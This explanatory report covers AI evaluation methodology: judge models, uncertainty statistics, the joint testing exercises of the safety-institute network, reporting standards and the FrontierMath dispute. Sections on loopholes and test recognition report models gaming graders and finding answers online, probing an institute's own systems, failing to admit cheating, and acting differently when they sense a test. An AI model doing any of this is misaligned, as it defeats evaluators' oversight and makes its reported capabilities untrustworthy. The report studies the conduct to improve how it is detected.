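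The percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items available for tuning is usually what matters. With 10,000 items, a few hundred might be enough to tune on, and keeping the rest for the final test would give a much more precise score. The percentages also work poorly for small benchmarks. If 20–30% of UK AISI's 95 narrow cyber tasks were kept for the reported score, that would leave only 19 to 28 tasks, and a single task would move the score by about four or five percentage points. It may be better to tune on a similar benchmark and save all 95 tasks for the result. An evaluator who gives every model the same fixed prompt doesn't need a tuning set.

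Splitting the items creates a new problem for comparing scores. The Network tells evaluators to make their own split when a benchmark doesn't come with one, so two institutes could report scores on different questions from the same benchmark. A shared protocol would have to specify the split as well as the settings.

### Scoring by another model

UK AISI prefers open-ended questions to multiple choice in its question sets because they are closer to how people use chatbots, and because a model can't find the answer by ruling out the wrong options. However, software can't mark a written explanation by matching it to a stored answer. Responses are typically 100 to 400 words long, and marking thousands of them by hand would be slow.

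The usual solution is an automated judge, a second language model that marks each response against a rubric, a written description of what a good answer contains. Before relying on the judge, evaluators should have people mark a representative sample of the same responses, ideally without seeing the judge's marks. Evaluators can then measure how often the two sets of marks agree and whether the judge's marks are too high or too low.

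The human marks can also correct the final score. Suppose a judge passed 70% of 1,000 responses. On the 100 that people also marked, the judge passed 72% and the people passed 66%. The judge's pass rate was six points too high on the sample, so the corrected score for all 1,000 is 64%. This is the basic idea behind prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network suggests. The correction has its own uncertainty, which depends mainly on how many responses people marked.

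A judge that scores every model too high by the same amount does little harm to a ranking. A judge that scores only one model too high, perhaps because their writing styles are similar, does much more. Evaluators will miss this bias unless the human-scored sample includes responses from each model. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. The judge can also change when its provider updates it, so evaluators should keep the original responses and rescore them all with the same version. Where a simple rule can mark answers reliably, using it is usually safer.

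### Shared test software

Much of this procedure is routine programming, and each team that writes its own code can introduce its own errors. Inspect, UK AISI's free test software, queries the model, scores the results and records each run. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. The Network also recommends Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore.

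Common software makes it much easier for one institute to rerun another's test. It doesn't make their scores comparable by itself, because two teams that use Inspect can still choose different prompts, budgets and judges. A fault in the shared code could also affect everybody's results at once. The Network wants evaluators to record the exact version of the code along with the settings, which would at least show whose results need correcting.

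### Models that exploit loopholes in the test

A model can also score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its earlier tests for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for example on a website, rather than in training. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

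The successful cases were rare. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online, and one in which the older o3 did. o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by fitting its code to the tests without properly fixing the fault, which added about one point to its score. Attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it at least once on Cybench, and none succeeded.

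A test protocol should specify how to score cheating, because that decision can change a result more than the choice of model does. By June 2026, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its usual scaffold. The model's time horizon at 50% reliability was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

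UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and the institute thinks the details of training matter more. In one case, a setup error had made a task impossible, and the model's attempts to get into the institute's own test systems set off a security alert. Asking models whether they cheated doesn't work well, because they didn't consistently admit it and in less than half of cases described what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

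Evaluators have to look at what the model did. Warning signs of cheating include a correct answer with no work leading up to it, use of files or websites outside the task's scope, and code that handles only the cases in the test. Another is several models solving the same task by the same unintended route, as happened on some tasks in CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit known software flaws. A few spot checks aren't enough, because an evaluator who read 25 randomly chosen transcripts out of o4-mini's 498 would have about a 77% chance of missing all five successful cheats.

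CAISI therefore used other language models to search the transcripts, with a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes this process, in which people then confirmed each case of successful cheating. UK AISI tested its own automated monitor on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many it would miss. Both institutions warn that they may still miss some cases.

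Some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding. UK AISI's cyber tests require models to break into certain systems only, and models often described a forbidden action as allowed. CAISI recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark on what a model may use. Agreeing on what a model may use matters most for a shared standard, because if one institute allows internet searches and another counts them as cheating, the same behaviour will raise a model's score in the first test and lower it in the second.

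### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which makes its results a less reliable guide to that use. This is especially serious for propensity tests, which are meant to show how a model tends to behave when it isn't being tested.

UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. But a model can consider this possibility and then reject it, or accept it and behave no differently.

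Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower because it measures something else. Investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its text, and a judge model decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because if awareness makes a model more careful, the test understates the risk, and a count of aware transcripts can't show by how much.

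The most obvious sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its reasoning that the situation looks like one, and the Network asks evaluators to report such remarks alongside the results. It also warns that their absence proves nothing, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Evaluators can check more directly by running the same scenario in versions that look more and less like a test and comparing what the model does. Awareness matters much less if the behaviour stays the same, while a change gives the evaluator some idea of how far to trust the original result. However, even the most realistic version may still look artificial to the model.

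Bad behaviour in a test still counts when the model says it thought nothing was real. The incident in UK AISI's cyber tests involved real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed it in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

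## Calculating uncertainty and repeating tests across institutions

Suppose the cybersecurity agency runs two models under the same protocol and one scores three points higher. A different set of equally good items might have produced a tie, and another institute running the same test might get different scores for both models. The agency can estimate the effect of the choice of items from its own results, but to learn whether another institute would get different scores, it has to ask one to run the test.

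Evaluators broadly agree that they should report uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out what the Network's members agree on, calls uncertainty estimates critical for statistical validity. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmark papers showed that practice lags behind this consensus. The Network's guidance for third-party evaluators excludes the interpretation of results.

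### The error on a single score

Because a benchmark's items are only a sample, its score is an estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between that estimate and the score the model would get on the whole range of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent items, then:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.

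Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on a benchmark of 500 items. Model A gets 400 right, or 80%, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), about 1.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Model B gets 385 right, or 77%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points and an interval from 73.3% to 80.7%.

The formula fails on small benchmarks and on scores near 0% or 100%. It would give Astra's 100% on ExploitBench a standard error of zero, however few items the test contained, and its 40 out of 41 on the hardest FrontierMath problems an interval that reaches 102%. Wilson's method, a standard alternative, gives a range of about 87% to just under 100% for the FrontierMath score. In a position paper cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Bowyer and colleagues advise against the usual approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and many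 of the tests that matter most for safety are smaller than that.

### Comparing two models item by item

If Models A and B had each answered a different set of 500 items, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. The 3-point gap would then be only about 1.2 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −2 to +8 points, so B could be the better model.

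But both models answered the same items, and item-level data show where they differed:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 365 | 35 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 80 |

The models had the same result on 445 items. Of the other 55, A alone solved 35 and B alone solved 20. A paired comparison scores each item +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is still 3 points, but the standard error is now √((55/500 − 0.03²)/500), or about 1.5 points. This gives a z of about 2.0 and an interval of roughly 0.1 to 5.9 points.

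The evidence that A is better is now stronger, although the averages haven't changed. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the mix of easy and hard items that happened to be in the benchmark. A hard item tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of this uncertainty. How much it removes depends on how closely the two models' successes overlap. If A alone had solved 100 items and B alone 85, the averages would be the same, but the paired standard error would be about 2.7 points and z would be only 1.1. A reader who has only the averages can't tell these cases apart, which is one reason to archive item-level data.

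The agency still shouldn't treat a z of 2.0 as conclusive. An exact test on the 55 items where the models differed gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Model A is probably better, but the difference could be trivial.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores. For comparisons between models, it also recommends reporting the paired differences, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between scores. A table of ten models contains 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would produce about two false differences on average. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) therefore tests every pair, including those a user might prefer not to report, and adjusts the results for the number of comparisons.

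### Related items and repeated attempts

These calculations assume that each item adds separate information. Often it doesn't. Five questions about the same program are related, because a model that misunderstands the program may get all five wrong. If the items come in groups of *m* and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

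With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √2.2 (about 1.48), which raises Model A's from 1.8 to about 2.7 points. The 500 items carry as much information as 227 independent ones. If the item-by-item differences between A and B were correlated to the same degree, the paired standard error would rise to about 2.2 points and z would fall to 1.4, so the agency could no longer say with confidence that A was better.

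Using a single correlation for the whole benchmark is a simplification, since some groups contain near-duplicate questions and others contain questions that hardly overlap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the clustered formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* accounts for these differences, because it adds up the relationships between questions in each group directly from the data.

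Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. In early 2025, UK AISI collected 800 results on Cybench for the Network, but they came from only 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each task in each of two languages. Treating them as 800 independent results would make the standard error much too small. More attempts reduce the uncertainty from luck in a single run, but not the uncertainty from having only 40 tasks. This probably explains why the Network later found that uncertainty in cyber scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

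Either the choice of tasks or the variation between runs can be the larger source of uncertainty. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, 23 times in the same configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The simple formula for standard error gives 4.7 points for 95 tasks at the average score, so repeating the same test changed the score about as much as a new set of tasks would be expected to. Some of the variation came from the marking, because the judge model used newly generated criteria in each run.

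*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, found the opposite. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with 95% confidence that the model is at or above the 86th. The small samples of questions and of people each contributed more to this uncertainty than differences between runs did. An evaluator can find out which source matters more by running a test several times before deciding whether to add more runs or more questions.

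### How many items a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose Model A really is three points better than Model B. With 500 independent items and the same rate of disagreement as before, a paired comparison would detect the difference about 53% of the time, and an unpaired one about 21% of the time.

Researchers often aim for 80% power. Here that would take about 950 items with a paired comparison, or about 2,900 per model with an unpaired comparison. If the items came in groups with the design effect above, the paired comparison would need about 2,100.

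Some cyber benchmarks are far too small for this. On UK AISI's 95 narrow tasks, a paired comparison with one attempt per task and the same rate of disagreement would reach 80% power only if the true gap were nine or ten points. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were 2.8 points apart on the expert-level tasks. Failing to find a significant difference on a test this small is weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous, and an agency should be wary of any report that treats it as reassurance.

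*evalci* can do this calculation before the test begins, when there is still time to add items. The paper cites Card and colleagues' 2020 finding that standard-sized language test sets lacked the statistical power to detect many of the differences that papers reported as significant.

### Errors that no interval captures

An interval covers chance variation in the items and, if the evaluator has repeated the test, in the runs. It doesn't cover a mistake that affects every run in the same way, such as a wrong answer key, contamination, a poorly suited scaffold or a lenient judge. Adding more items narrows the interval but doesn't correct the mistake.

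In the Network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Singapore's score was 89.9% and the American one was 96.4%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 items, so this 6.5-point gap is more than six standard errors, and a standard test would have correctly ruled out chance. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning, not to the model's ability. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

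### The joint testing exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, described the corrected GSM8K results as aligned. The British score was 94.8%, with an error of 0.6 points, and the American error was 0.5 points. Each error matches one standard error for the full test set. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the scores is about two standard errors even if the comparison is treated as unpaired, although both institutes tested the same model on the same benchmark. That might be close enough for most purposes, but the institutes hadn't said beforehand what would count as aligned.

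The three institutes' results agreed less on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute measured an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. The teams had deliberately written different prompts for this test, and the American team spent longer on its prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Only the American institute ran the exercise's multilingual knowledge test, which covered fourteen languages. Afterwards, the Network discussed registering test plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

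The second exercise, whose first results appeared in February 2025, examined safeguards in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*.

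Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia independently reran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests on slightly different computing setups. The reruns could have been a good test of reproducibility, but the account doesn't compare them with Singapore's scores. Singapore also repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and the institutes judged the results "sufficiently consistent" without giving a figure. The main results come from one run per language.

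The judge model was a bigger problem. On 400 Japanese prompts, it accepted 359 responses from one model and 389 from the other, while human annotators accepted 319 and 370. The judge overstated the first model's acceptance rate by 10 points and the second's by about 5, which reduced the gap between them from 12.75 points to 7.5. Two institutes could reproduce the judge's scores exactly and still be wrong about the size of the difference. The human marks weren't fully independent, because the annotators could see which model had written each response and whether the judge had accepted it.

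A smaller cyber strand tested Mistral Large on Cybench and a French benchmark. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on the prompts in advance, which saved time in the analysis. But the United Kingdom ran all the tests, so the strand couldn't show whether another institute would get the same results.

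The third exercise tested agents, and its results were published in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe it in detail in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The same countries and the European Commission took part. One strand measured whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay). Singapore ran the main tests once for each model and language, and the other institutes translated the tasks and marked the results.

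With 156 tasks, a difference between languages has to be large to be distinguished from chance. One agent behaved safely on 57.1% of the English tasks and 47.4% of the Farsi ones. If these are treated as independent samples, the gap of almost 10 points has a standard error of about 5.6 points and a z-score of 1.7. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, so a paired comparison might have shown whether the difference was real. Canada, which marked the Farsi results, suspected that some of the safe behaviour in Farsi was really a lack of ability, because the agents more often failed to operate the translated tools. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The French chapter gives the same agent's English score as 60%, so even that figure isn't entirely stable.

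Human annotators and judge models agreed less than in the second exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement rate of about 23% for one judge model and 28% for the other. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether it was harmful to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some tried to decide on a pass or a fail in doubtful cases, while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess.

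The other strand came closer to a replication. UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier ones from Intercode, another capture-the-flag benchmark. They agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens, then each institute varied some settings. In the pooled results, the benchmark had by far the largest influence on the success rate, and changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. The intervals were wide, though, so the analysis could have missed modest effects.

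This strand also shows that faults in a test can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of the other's. One task named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. The written findings also contain an error. According to the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F hardly changed, but the list of key findings reverses the two. The detailed version is more credible because it comes with the data.

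### What a proper comparison needs

Two laboratories that want to check each other's results should use the same version of the model, run at the same numerical precision, with the same test items and written protocol. Anyone who marks the responses shouldn't know which model or laboratory produced them, or what the judge model decided. Before they begin, the laboratories should state a tolerance, which is the largest difference they will accept as agreement.

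Laboratories need enough test items to show that their scores agree within the tolerance. Suppose two laboratories run the same model on 500 items and set a tolerance of three points. The model passes 14 items only at the first laboratory and 12 only at the second. The difference in scores is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +2.4, which is within the tolerance. With 100 items and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend about 4.5 points either way, so the laboratories couldn't claim agreement even if their scores were identical. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show agreement, because a comparison with very few items would almost never find one.

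None of the Network's exercises met all of these conditions:

| Exercise | Same test at several institutes | Scoring | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Yes, for two benchmarks, with differences in prompts or software | Automatic, with different code at first | None stated |
| February 2025, languages | Japanese and Mandarin Chinese only | Annotators saw the model's identity and the judge's decision | "Sufficiently consistent", with no figure |
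| July 2025, leaks and fraud | No, Singapore ran the main tests | Partly blind, with the judge's decisions on a separate sheet | None stated |
| July 2025, cyber | Common baseline settings, but pooled results | Automatic | None stated |

The exercises' stated purpose was to improve methods, and they did, so it would be unfair to call them failed replications. The Network aligned its cyber prompts after the pilot and moved the judge's decisions off the annotators' main sheet after the second exercise. But the exercises provide little evidence that two institutes can now test a frontier model separately and get the same answer. The American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 provides little evidence of this either, because CAISI explains that they ran "separate but complementary tests".

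The Network's next step is more guidance, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A direct comparison between the institutes might not need a new exercise. If each of the three institutes in the 2025 cyber strand ran the common baseline itself, they could publish each institute's score on every item and show how closely the scores agreed.

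## Reporting results and choosing what to keep private

Institutes that run the same test can compare results only if their reports contain the same information, but most published reports don't contain enough for anyone to repeat the test. Evaluators omit some details through carelessness and withhold others because publishing a test can spoil it or help an attacker.

### What another team needs

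ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's innovation department for the Network, argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. With this, a reader can interpret a score. To repeat the test, another team would need more detail:

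- the exact version of the model, its safeguards, and the company or software that ran it
- the test items, the version of the benchmark and any split between tuning and reporting
- the full prompts, tools and scaffold, with the version of the code
- the temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and number of attempts
- the scoring rule and, for a judge model, its version, prompt and rubric
- the response and score for every item, including any attempts the tester threw out
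- the standard error and the method of calculating it
- who paid for the test, who saw the items beforehand, and how many models or settings the tester tried before picking the one in the report

The last item was the main issue in two disputes in 2025, one over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and the other over the ranking site Chatbot Arena.

### Converting results into one format

Evaluators who do record these details store them in incompatible ways. Some have detailed logs, while others publish only a table in a PDF. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and a public database. By early May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, and these results had arrived in 31 formats.

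After an evaluator runs a test in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, a converter reads the log and sorts its contents into blocks. One block covers who ran the test and whether they also developed the model. Another covers the model and how the evaluator accessed it, and a third covers settings such as temperature. The results block records each score, its range, and whether higher is better. If the log contains individual responses, the converter puts them in a companion file. A validator then checks the record for missing required fields and wrong data types.

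There are similar converters for HELM and EleutherAI's harness. Contributors can leave most fields blank, because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so conflicting scores stay visible. For example, researchers had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It took an investigation to discover that different test software had caused the gap. With both records in one format, a reader can see the difference in software immediately.

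The format also shows when two results with the same name were calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if the tester averages over tokens and 8.79 if the tester averages over words, although the model's predictions are identical. Anyone who compared the two numbers without their labels would think the model had been damaged.

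Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark they couldn't compare anything, because the order of the data had changed and the same recipe now selected different items. On another, the official responses from one model, Pythia, were empty and had scored zero, so anyone who saw only the average would have thought Pythia was a very weak model. The rerun produced real answers, which scored slightly better, though still badly.

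IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the database's results could cost up to $370,000, not counting agent tests, reasoning models or repeated runs. Reusing old results could save much of that money if they are reported in enough detail to be trusted.

### What public results leave out

They mostly don't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built on this database, that flags missing information, and applies it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

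| Missing information | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Token limit | 95.6% of combinations |
| Temperature | 93.9% of combinations |
| Evaluation plan and limits, for agent tests | 100% of agent-test combinations |
| A result from a second party | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |

The first row sets a low standard. For an ordinary test, the basic settings are just the temperature and the token limit, so a result could meet the standard and still be impossible to repeat. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

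When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. For 98.2% of model-metric pairs, only one source reported a score, so nobody can check for disagreement.

These figures overstate how much evaluators left undisclosed. A setting missing from the database may be in a PDF that nobody has converted. The problem is worse for Reuel and colleagues' finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, or three of 28 fields. Many of those fields come from automatically generated documentation cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, and its low score partly reflects the tool's coverage.

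The percentages also depend on the counting method. In *Every Eval Ever*, 2% of all results name the platform that served the model, but the average is 27% if each of the 31 formats counts equally. IBM Research quotes the 2% for platforms next to a figure of under 25% for temperature, but the temperature figure gives each format equal weight. By that method, platform and temperature are reported about equally often.

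### Releasing the score on every item

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that reporting an average score isn't enough, even with full settings. They want evaluators to release each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. Their archive, OpenEval, now holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

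Results on bAbI Task 15, a test of basic deduction, show what an average can hide. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. If the test measured deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. Jiang and colleagues sorted the items into three groups by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Items with the answers "mouse" and "cat" made up nearly all of the third.

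So a model's score depends partly on which animal it tends to name. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right without deducing anything. The grouping is a good reason not to treat the average as a measure of reasoning, though it doesn't show that models never reason on this test.

One objection to releasing item-level data is that it takes extra work. Jiang and colleagues reply that the responses already exist, so evaluators only have to convert, check and upload them. This seems right for a single test, although somebody still has to maintain the archive. A harder objection to answer is that releasing the items may put them in the next model's training data.

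### The conflict over publishing test items

A contaminated model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an experiment on GPT-4 with easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems aren't many, but chance would very rarely produce such a clean split.

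Developers can try to filter known test items out of training data. Benchmark makers help by adding a canary string, an unusual piece of text that marks a file as test material. ISED notes that it's generally hard to keep anything public out of a training set. Companies can also use published items to generate similar practice questions, which a filter for the original wording would miss.

For some tests, misuse is a bigger worry than contamination. A test of biological or cyber knowledge may contain detailed questions and correct answers about making weapons or attacking computers, and publishing it would give that knowledge to anyone who wanted it. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same.

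Errors are harder to find in a secret test. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because outsiders could read the questions, but outsiders could read only a handful of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the FrontierMath problems had errors, and its 2026 review addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing the higher figure, but for well over a year nobody else could challenge the lower one.

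Secret questions can also leak. When an evaluator tests a commercial model, every question normally goes to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep a copy of them all. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, which also keeps its current questions secret, but students who take it remember a few questions at most.

### Public, private and hybrid benchmarks

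Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its design and its content. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answers, and the rules for marking them and combining the scores. They recommend publishing the design and keeping the content private.

| Approach | Example | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
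|---|---|---|---|
| Public design and items | Stanford's HELM | Almost everything, including faulty items | Models can train on the items |
| Private items, few design details | SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | The scores and a general account of the method | Readers have to trust the tester |
| Public design, private items | NIST's face recognition test | The method and detailed results | Outsiders can't find faulty items |

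The case for hiding test questions draws on economic models of how people respond to rewards. A developer that knows exactly which questions count can put all its effort into those questions. If the questions are hidden or change at random, it has to improve across the whole subject. This result depends on the assumption that developers would otherwise game the test. If preparing for a test makes a model better at the real task, publishing the questions does much less harm.

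Supporters of full openness respond that any hidden part favours whoever has special access to it, and that benchmark makers can counter contamination by adding new items. Supporters of full secrecy think an accurate score matters more than a reproducible one, but readers then have to take a lot on trust. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks, so even an honest test may resemble the data its clients bought.

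The hybrid is the best of the three for most safety tests, but Truong and colleagues' version needs two changes. First, a shared standard should make its marking rules public, since two institutes can't compare scores if neither knows how the other marked the answers. Truong and colleagues count these rules as content to hide, partly because companies can tune their models to Chatbot Arena's published rating formula, yet they also list scoring methods among the things to publish. Second, somebody independent has to read the hidden items, since FrontierMath's public design did not reveal its faulty answers. NIST can fill this role for face recognition because it has no competing product.

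ISED's proposal for selective disclosure provides for such a reader. The public would get enough information to understand the result but not enough to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluators, could see more sensitive material under controls. Developers would get detailed findings, including the weaknesses they need to fix. For the cybersecurity agency's exploit test, the public report could describe how experts wrote and checked the tasks and include a few invented examples, while another institute in the Network would receive the tasks themselves. If a benchmark is classified, like the American government's for cyber capability, only people with clearance can check the actual tasks.

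ISED's aims are in some tension, because a detailed report to a developer can give away the test items. ISED therefore proposes holding some items back as a control. If a model does much better on the released items than on comparable held-back ones, contamination is a likely explanation. ISED suggests that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of items to reduce the risk substantially, and says that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

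Open research problems avoid part of the conflict. The Erdős problems that Burnham describes can be public because they had no solution to leak when Epoch AI chose them. Once somebody publishes a proof of one, that solution can leak like any other.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 that scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that Epoch AI had kept this quiet until the day of the o3 announcement.

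The story came out through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the LessWrong forum by an Epoch AI contractor. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder's account of the post, most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post. He said the contract had limited what Epoch AI could disclose, and that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

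Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. However, the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so it doesn't excuse Epoch AI's silence on that point.

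None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. There was also no finished holdout set to check the 25% against. Besiroglu's reply had referred to one as if it existed, but Epoch AI later said it was still finalising the set. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging muddled and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. This was fair, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them.

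Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states OpenAI's role on the benchmark's page. The holdout also improved for the hardest tier. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, while Epoch AI withheld the questions and solutions for the other 20.

Epoch AI has since used the holdouts as a check. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the lower-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it didn't. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

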